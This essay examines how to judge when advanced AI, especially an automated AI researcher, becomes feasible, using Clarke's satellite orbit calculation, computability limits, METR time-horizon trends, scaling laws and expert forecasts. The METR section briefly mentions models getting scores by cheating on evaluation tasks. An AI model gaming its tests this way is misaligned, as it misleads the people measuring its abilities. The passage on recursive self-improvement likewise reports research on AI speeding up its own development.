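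The distance follows from Newton's laws. The Earth's gravity gives the satellite an acceleration of GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and r the distance from the Earth's centre. A body that completes a circle of radius r in time T needs an acceleration of 4π²r/T². Setting the two equal and solving for r gives:

r = (GMT²/4π²)^(1/3)

For the Earth, GM is about 3.986 × 10¹⁴ cubic metres per second squared. The Earth turns once relative to the stars in 23 hours 56 minutes, or about 86,164 seconds. The formula then gives a radius of 42,164 km, which matches the figure in Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications* and puts the satellite about 35,787 km above sea level. Clarke used a 24-hour period and gave the radius as 42,000 km.

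He worked through the other parts of the system in the same way. A rocket must reach about 8 km per second to enter the lowest orbit, and he added 2 km per second for air resistance and steering corrections. He calculated that a transmitter of about 1.2 kilowatts could broadcast to the whole side of the Earth facing the station, while London's television service used about 3 kilowatts to cover a radius of less than fifty miles. Sunlight would supply far more power than the station needed, and the Earth's shadow would never block it for much longer than an hour.

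Clarke also pointed out that his system depended on radio waves travelling between the ground and outer space, and that nobody had direct evidence that they could. He suggested testing this by sending instruments up on captured German V-2 rockets or by looking for radio echoes from the Moon, which US Army engineers detected in January 1946. Anyone arguing that a technology is feasible should name in advance, as Clarke did, the kind of result that would rule it out.

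Clarke was right about the orbit, the relays and solar power, and three evenly spaced satellites can cover most of the inhabited world. He was wrong about how people would build and run the satellites. He imagined space stations with living quarters and a regular rocket service for the crew. CBS News explains that he expected the crews to replace worn-out vacuum tubes, since nobody had yet invented the transistor. He also thought atomic-powered rockets were probably less than twenty years away.

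Clarke's timing was too cautious. In *Peacetime Uses for V2*, a letter Wireless World printed in February 1945, he placed the relay satellites "perhaps half a century ahead". He later recalled in American Heritage that a transmitter on an orbiting missile broadcast President Eisenhower's Christmas message in December 1958. Early Bird, the first commercial satellite in the orbit he described, went up in April 1965. More than 500 active satellites were using that orbit in 2021, according to Lakdiva.

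Most of his mistakes were in parts of the article that he had not calculated. The radius of an orbit doesn't depend on what people invent or decide to pay for, but the need for a crew and the launch date do. He had no design for the atomic rocket and simply assumed that atomic power would make the exhaust about a thousand times faster. One famous success is also weak evidence of how well science-fiction writers predict the future, since people remember the article partly because it came true.

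Experts disagreed about whether the science behind Drexler's own proposal was mature enough. *Nanosystems* (1992) pointed to living cells as an existing example of machinery that builds with molecules, and argued from physics and known chemistry that artificial versions could work, as Foresight Institute's *Part I* describes. Two years earlier, Garfinkel (1990) had argued the opposite in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, under the heading "Chemistry says it can't happen". Nobody has since built the kind of general-purpose factory Drexler described. This doesn't refute him, because exploratory engineering sets no date, but without a date nobody can test such a proposal merely by waiting.

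### Why AI is harder to design in advance

Clarke could use Newton's laws to calculate an orbit and predict how a satellite system would work, but no comparable theory predicts an AI model's abilities from its design. Developers can calculate how much memory and computing power a training run will use, and they can often predict how far the model's average error at predicting text will fall. They can't tell from these figures whether the model will choose a promising research question or learn an unfamiliar game. To find out, they have to train the model and test it. Even then, the result depends on the harness, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

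Safety margins don't help much either. A rocket engineer who is unsure about air resistance can add fuel, but an AI developer who is unsure whether a model will have good research judgement doesn't know what to increase, or by how much. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had money to spare, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped.

*Theoretical Applied Science* contrasts exploratory engineering, which uses proven theory to design things, with long-range weather forecasting, for which scientists had no proven theory in the 1960s. People who expect larger models to produce AGI are predicting that an unproven theory will turn out to be correct, and so are people who are certain that larger models never will. Engineers can, however, design data centres and chips from established physics.

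Without a theory, researchers often look inside a model for signs of general ability, which are easy to misread. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) examined a widely shared claim that language models had learned maps of the world. Other researchers had used a simple statistical method to recover the coordinates of places from a model's internal activity. Altmeyer and colleagues fed data about places, including blurred coordinates, into a small, untrained neural network with random settings, and the same kind of method still recovered a rough map.

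They then predicted inflation from the internal activity of a model that other researchers had trained to classify statements by the US central bank. Sentences about rising prices produced high predictions, as they would if the model understood economics, but so did sentences about rising numbers of birds.

These experiments show that a meaningful pattern inside a model is too common to count as evidence of AGI by itself, though they don't prove that large language models lack understanding. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the strong claim, and that researchers should use tests that the claim could fail. The bird sentences are a good example, since anyone who believed the model understood economics could have predicted that they would have no effect.

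### What mathematics rules out

A few imagined machines are mathematically impossible. In 1936, Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

The proof supposes that such a program, H, exists. A programmer could then write another program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H answers "stops", D runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and cannot be right about every program.

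Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. One consequence for AI is that no automatic checker could correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it would ever produce some forbidden output. The theorems concern idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but checking them all would usually take too long to be useful.

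Undecidability rules out the universal safety scanner a novelist might imagine, but it doesn't stop engineers from proving that a particular program is safe. They can write the program in a form that makes proofs easier, and they can use checkers that sometimes return "unknown". A company could therefore verify one carefully built control program without contradicting any theorem.

Some philosophers have tried to draw much stronger conclusions from results of this kind. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. John Lucas and later Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that these statements are true, and that the human mind therefore can't be a machine. Turing had already answered a similar objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He accepted that every particular machine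 has such limits, but replied that nobody had shown that people are free of them. To see that Gödel's statement is true, a mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and if the system is complicated enough, it's possible that nobody knows this. An AI that does research also doesn't need to answer every mathematical question, since human researchers don't.

Chaos limits prediction for a different reason. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in the initial measurements would extend the forecast by two days, and making them a thousand times more accurate would extend it by about twenty. Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, because it comes from details nobody measured. A machine that predicts whether it will rain in a given town on a particular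 afternoon ten years from now is therefore science fiction.

Forecasters can still make better predictions within the limit, and they can predict averages, such as how much warmer July will be than January. Control is often easier than prediction. A person can balance a broomstick on one hand by making constant corrections, even though small errors grow quickly.

Chaotic brain activity would not rule out simulating a brain. It would be a problem for a machine that had to predict exactly what a particular person will say next year, but an emulation only has to behave as a capable person could. Similarly, a weather model can generate realistic storms even though it can't predict next month's.

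Most claims that advanced AI is impossible are not supported by a theorem. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect and reject many such claims, and note that a generation ago people would have considered much of today's AI impossible. Their survey is not neutral, since they believe AI is dangerous and classify sceptics by the kind of mistake they think sceptics have made. Their historical point shows that confident denials are unreliable, but not that any particular machine is feasible. A claim of impossibility should meet the same standard as a feasibility argument by specifying exactly what cannot be built, on what assumptions, and what result would prove the claim wrong.

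### How fiction enters research

Ideas from fiction often reach laboratories and company presentations without any such argument. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026), in *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, distinguish three uses of imagined technology. Science fiction is an art that comments on the present through invented futures. In "fictional technofutures", companies, researchers and politicians borrow images from science fiction to explain or promote real projects. "Sociotechnical fictions" are statements within science and industry that people treat as facts although they are not yet true.

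One invention can pass through all three categories. Audiences of the film *Minority Report* saw a computer controlled by hand gestures as part of an imaginary world. The interface becomes a fictional technofuture when engineers refer to the film to explain what they want to build. It becomes a sociotechnical fiction when they include it in a research roadmap or build a prototype, because it then guides what people fund and design.

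Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert classify AGI as a sociotechnical fiction. They argue that experts disagree about it, that scientific evidence of its viability is lacking, and that its promoters have described it as almost godlike. The last point is fair criticism of some promoters, but it concerns superintelligence far beyond the human level. The human brain is evidence that AI matching people is physically possible, though nobody has demonstrated a way to build it or can reliably predict when it will exist.

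They explain that the three kinds differ in their relation to scientific authority, however realistic they are, so the category of sociotechnical fictions was never meant to measure feasibility. Their list of sociotechnical fictions also includes nuclear fusion. In December 2022 a US laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but a commercial fusion power station is still a promise. A roadmap or an investment plan can make a promise look like a finding, so a reader has to look for the evidence behind it.

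Films also shape how people picture advanced AI. Altmeyer and colleagues cite a study of 134 popular science-fiction films that found 108 different robots. Of these, 74 had a human shape, and 68 of those could interact with people at an almost human level. Real AI looks very different. The agents that carry out research tasks at OpenAI, for example, are software without bodies.

It is harder to establish how much the films influence anyone. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, finds that science fiction gives people a shared frame of reference for AI, but that its effects on the public are complex and depend heavily on context. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* counted 121 relevant mentions of 18 famous robots in 102 computing publications published between 1973 and 2017.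 Philosophical papers mentioned them more often than technical ones did. A mention may be just a joke or an illustration, so the count shows that researchers know these robots but not that the robots shaped their work.

Bakshi defends a limited use of fiction in research. He relies on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between how people arrive at a hypothesis and how they support it. Researchers can get a hypothesis from a novel, but they need evidence from elsewhere to support it. His example is Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", about a library that contains every possible book. Bakshi gives the story no weight as evidence, but he reads it as an early version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols that refer only to other symbols could mean anything.

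This is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't correct a bias in which hypotheses people think of. Grba warns that science fiction can make certain ideas so attractive that researchers neglect the alternatives. Someone who drew hypotheses only from popular films would study many talking robots with human bodies and few systems like the disembodied agents that now write software. Careful testing could eliminate the bad hypotheses, but it couldn't add the ones the films left out.

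## When does a trend make a missing capability probable?

A feasibility argument can show that engineers could build a system, but it rarely gives a date. To estimate one, researchers often extend a measured trend into the future. This assumes that the measurement tracks the capability they care about and that whatever has driven the trend will last long enough. For the automated AI researcher, the trend is steep and has recently held up well, but the measured tasks differ from research in important ways.

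To extrapolate a trend, the forecaster chooses a measure, fits a curve to past results, decides what value would count as the capability, and extends the curve until it reaches that value. The forecaster then checks that money, computing power and other inputs can keep growing that long.

### Choosing a measure

A percentage score is the simplest measure, but it can't exceed 100%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI lists a score of 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023 and 87% for xAI's Grok 4 two years later. A straight line through those scores rises 26 points a year and passes 100% in January 2026, so it can't predict scores after that. A benchmark also can't distinguish between models of different ability if they all score 0% or all score 100%. Epoch AI explains that models now pass through the useful middle range so quickly that a single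 benchmark rarely shows a long trend.

When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

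The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early answers may therefore have been right but marked wrong. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the first score would have been about 47% instead of 5%. Even on that extreme assumption, the models went from solving about half the problems to solving nearly all of them.

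Extending the earlier scores would not have predicted this. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported that the best FrontierMath score rose from about 10% to about 25% between January and October 2025. A straight line through those figures reaches little more than 40% by September 2026.

One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into an index with no upper limit, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index. The index can track progress for years, but nobody knows how many points an automated researcher would need. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take a person, a unit people already understand.

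### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an article by Second Thoughts, explains that the advantage of this measure is that it puts a one-second question and an eight-hour research problem on the same scale, so a single chart can include both GPT-2 and current models.

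Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one that requires writing code to process payments from different time zones and currencies without recording any twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience and asks them to complete tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts distort less than an ordinary average. The AI model then tries each task six times, inside a harness that METR has adjusted on a separate set of practice tasks. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score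 by cheating and rescore them.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. It can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the probability is one half.

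In spring 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If h is exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.84. The curve then gives a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task and 12% on a task that takes a person 167 hours, roughly a working month. Nobody had tested the model on tasks that long, so the 12% is an extrapolation.

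A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, so the chance on a particular task can be higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

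The final step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing faulty ones, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The old tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by 20 days. Several organisations later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

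### Projecting to a month of work

A forecaster projecting the trend has to decide which time horizon would count as the missing capability. For an automated researcher, a working month of 167 hours is a reasonable choice, because a model that could finish a month-long project would no longer need people to divide the work into small assignments. A 50% success rate might be enough if the result is easy to check and the model can try again. If a failure would be serious or hard to notice, 80% is a better threshold, and even that may be too low.

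The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the starting point. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The 167-hour target is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. At 80% reliability, the starting point is Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes, and the target is 5.75 doublings away. The table shows these numbers of doublings multiplied by the three published doubling times.

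| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 3 h 6 min at 80% success, spring 2026 | 5.75 | Third quarter of 2027 | Early 2028 | Third quarter of 2029 |

Newer measurements offer a rough test of the first row. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results for recent public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

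Astra came out in September, seven months after Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, 12 hours in February becomes 40 hours in September, a normal working week. Doubling every 89 days gives 62 hours, and doubling every seven months gives 24. The four-month trend therefore predicted Astra's result well, although METR had changed its tasks again and "about a week" is imprecise. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working month around April 2027.

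Earlier forecasts from the same data were too cautious. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that in January 2026 she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Astra seems to have reached the top of her range by September. She had relied mostly on the slower long-run trend and raised her forecast a little in case the recent acceleration was real.

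### Why the projection is not a forecast of real work

The measurements are least certain for very long tasks, which matter most for the projection. METR has few of these tasks, and Cotra notes that for many of them it had to estimate how long a person would need. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, the lower figure puts the date for a working month at October 2027, and the higher figure puts it at July 2026, which has already passed. David Rein of METR has called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

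By summer, METR's old tasks were too easy for the best models. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in June it obtained three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol, none of which it considered robust. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, but longer tasks are harder to time.

A tenfold increase in task length may not always bring the same increase in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models progressed through this easier range between early 2023 and the end of 2024. A trend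 fitted to those years could therefore exaggerate how fast models will progress through longer tasks, although they haven't slowed down so far.

A larger problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most work, with complete instructions and answers that software can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes, as METR itself does, that the tasks don't involve other people or agents, and that few penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. He also objects that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

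His conclusion goes too far, because OpenAI's internal figures show that models with longer horizons have also become more useful in real research. But those figures imply much shorter horizons than METR's. In October, agents finished slightly fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour assignments, so their 50% horizon was at most about three hours, compared with about a week for the best models on METR's tasks.

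The type of work also makes a large difference. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but very different time horizons.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons at 80% success. By his calculation, they are about 9 minutes for agents at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where he raised the figure to allow for impossible tasks and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster.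 Adjusting for a tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three or four times, which he attributes to the messiness of real work. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's trend.

The starting point changes the date at least as much as the doubling time does. Starting from 50% success on three-hour tasks in October 2026, tasks that take a working month are 5.8 doublings away. AI would reach them in September 2028 if the doubling time is four months, or in early 2030 if it is seven. Nobody has shown that success on real assignments grows at either rate.

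METR's newest tests require some of the judgement that research needs. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) had six models do real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, although two of them lead its Capabilities Index.

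The trend therefore makes it probable that, by the end of 2027, some model will complete half of a set of month-long software tasks that have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The trend is much weaker evidence for an automated researcher by that date, because research also requires choosing the question and recognising a good answer, and no comparable trend exists for those abilities.

### Scaling laws

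METR's trend records what has happened without explaining why. Scaling laws come closer to an explanation, since they relate a model's performance to its size and training data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text (a "token", usually a word or part of one). N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

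Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which their formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among about 6.9 equally likely tokens at each step, and a loss of 1.81 to choosing among about 6.1. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the published constants fitted Hoffmann's data poorly, but the general pattern of steady and diminishing gains held.

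A predicted loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Nobody knows, for example, what loss corresponds to good research judgement. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could lower it by learning which surnames are common in Norway or by learning to check a proof, and the average alone doesn't show which it learned.

The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Bengio and colleagues note that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, so someone who followed only the size of those runs would have missed them. The loss is still useful for tracking the first stage. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, the same quantity as the 6.9 and 6.1 above, and has suggested that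 others use it to follow progress.

### Sudden emergence

If abilities can appear without warning, a flat trend is poor evidence that a capability is far off. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models.

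Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently of the others, earns the point about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it earns the point 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in one large collection of benchmarks appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

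This helps forecasters, who can look for the underlying steady improvement. It helps less when someone needs the complete answer, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues also found that partial credit didn't always remove the threshold. On several benchmarks, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even with continuous scoring.

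A more recent surprise was how well GPT-6 Astra did without writing out any reasoning before it answered. Using results from 2019 to April 2026, researchers had predicted that models' 50% horizon for such answers might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon in 2026 at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the low end of the widest range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

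One model that beats a trend doesn't show that AI usually advances in jumps, and Google DeepMind assumes in its safety planning that it won't. But the missed forecast used more than seven years of data and failed within months, so progress that has been smooth for years may not stay smooth.

### Can the inputs keep growing?

Each doubling has so far required more computing power. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. It examined limits in electricity, chip production, training data and the time that signals take to travel between chips, and found that electricity and chips were the tightest. It concluded that by 2030 a company could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as were needed to train GPT-4.

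At fourfold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 6.6 years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the trend would reach that limit in late 2029. Every date in the table above falls earlier, so on these estimates a shortage of power or chips is unlikely to stop the trend before those dates. However, Epoch AI estimated what industry could supply, and companies also have to decide that the next training run is worth the money.

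So far, the leading AI companies have had more money to spend each year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Much of that increase came from Anthropic. Todd doesn't doubt the figures or their importance, but he leaves open whether the company can keep growing so fast now that it is large.

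Text is scarcer. Another Epoch AI study, *Will we run out of data?* (2024), estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They can also train on images and video, generate artificial text, or rely more on reinforcement learning, which works best where software can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other skills may not have benefited as much. If text runs out, the gap between checkable tasks and other tasks could therefore widen.

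Reinforcement learning may also have given the trend a temporary boost. While it takes up 1% of the training budget, a developer can spend ten times as much on it by adding only 9% to the total. Once it takes up half, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that growth in the horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. The November results show no slowdown yet, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

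### Does AI research speed itself up?

The projection would underestimate the pace of progress if AI were making AI research faster. Better models would help researchers build the next models sooner, and those would help even more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models recursive self-improvement as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the strength of the whole loop. Suppose one improvement in AI speeds up research enough to cause a second improvement half as large, which causes a third half as large as the second. The improvements keep shrinking and add up to only twice the first. If each were 1.2 times as large as the one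 before, they would keep growing until something else ran short. From the data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, but were getting stronger.

Two months later, METR published the most direct evidence so far. Four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal test scores and staff. They estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. The scores included three internal models better than any that Anthropic had released. METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

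Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

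The cause is also in dispute. METR ruled out additional computing power as the main explanation. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier. OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch AI's index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024.

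METR had earlier tested directly whether AI can improve the training of AI, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to beat a record that people had reduced from 45 minutes to under two. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%. People had spent roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% reduction, so the models were competitive only for small improvements. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the record was already very hard to beat.

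METR's estimate and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues can both be right. In the example where each gain is half the previous one, the total gain levels off at twice the original improvement. Speed at one company could therefore double while the loops are still too weak to sustain themselves, but it could also double early in a runaway process.

Halving the time to a month-long horizon because of this finding would count much of the speed-up twice, since the doubling time of 3.6 months comes from models that companies built with AI assistance. The dates would move earlier only if AI began to contribute more to research than it did while those models were in development. They would move later if the extra computing power or the gains from reinforcement learning ran out first.

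## What do expert forecasts add, and how accurate have they been?

There is no trend data yet on how well AI chooses research questions or recognises good answers, so any estimate of when an automated AI researcher will arrive relies partly on judgement. Expert forecasts record that judgement in a form that others can compare and later score. In the past few years, most forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Their accuracy over longer periods is poor or, more often, unknown.

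### Turning an expectation into a forecast

"AI will soon do research by itself" is too vague to be judged right or wrong. It becomes a forecast once someone defines the event, sets a deadline, writes resolution criteria (the conditions that decide whether the event has happened) and gives a probability. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system working without human help will write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The criteria allow at most three submissions, so the system can't succeed just by submitting many papers.

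Once the deadline passes, anyone can score the forecast. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who said 40% scores 0.36 if the paper is accepted and 0.16 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Over many forecasts, people can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match what happened. For example, events considered 40% likely should happen about 40% of the time.

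Good resolution criteria are hard to write. Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, has a question about the first "general AI system". To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on sets of exam questions and programming problems. Observers could check each result, but an AI that ran a whole research programme would fail if it couldn't build the car. An AI that passed every test might also still be unable to do a job.

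Some question writers name a judge instead. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The institute's current panel of experts forecasts whether more than half of its own members will agree that AGI exists. A judge can deal with cases nobody foresaw, but forecasters have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the technology.

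For some future technologies, nobody can yet write adequate criteria for judging whether a forecast came true. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050. The experts also gave a 4.5% chance for 2025. That year has passed, but nobody can score the forecast because there is no accepted test for subjective experience. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresented people who already considered the subject important.

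Even a forecast with a date and a probability can be unclear. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be powerful enough to build its own successor autonomously. This is very close to a forecast of the automated researcher, but it concerns what a system could do. If no company let its AI try, people could still disagree about whether Clark had been right.

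### Surveys, panels, markets and stories

The simplest way to collect forecasts is to ask many experts the same questions. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has done this with researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey. A survey of this size shows how much opinions vary within the field. But Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

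Unlike respondents to an ordinary survey, experts in a Delphi study read each other's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. They answer anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study that MIT researchers published in June 2026, in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds. The experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

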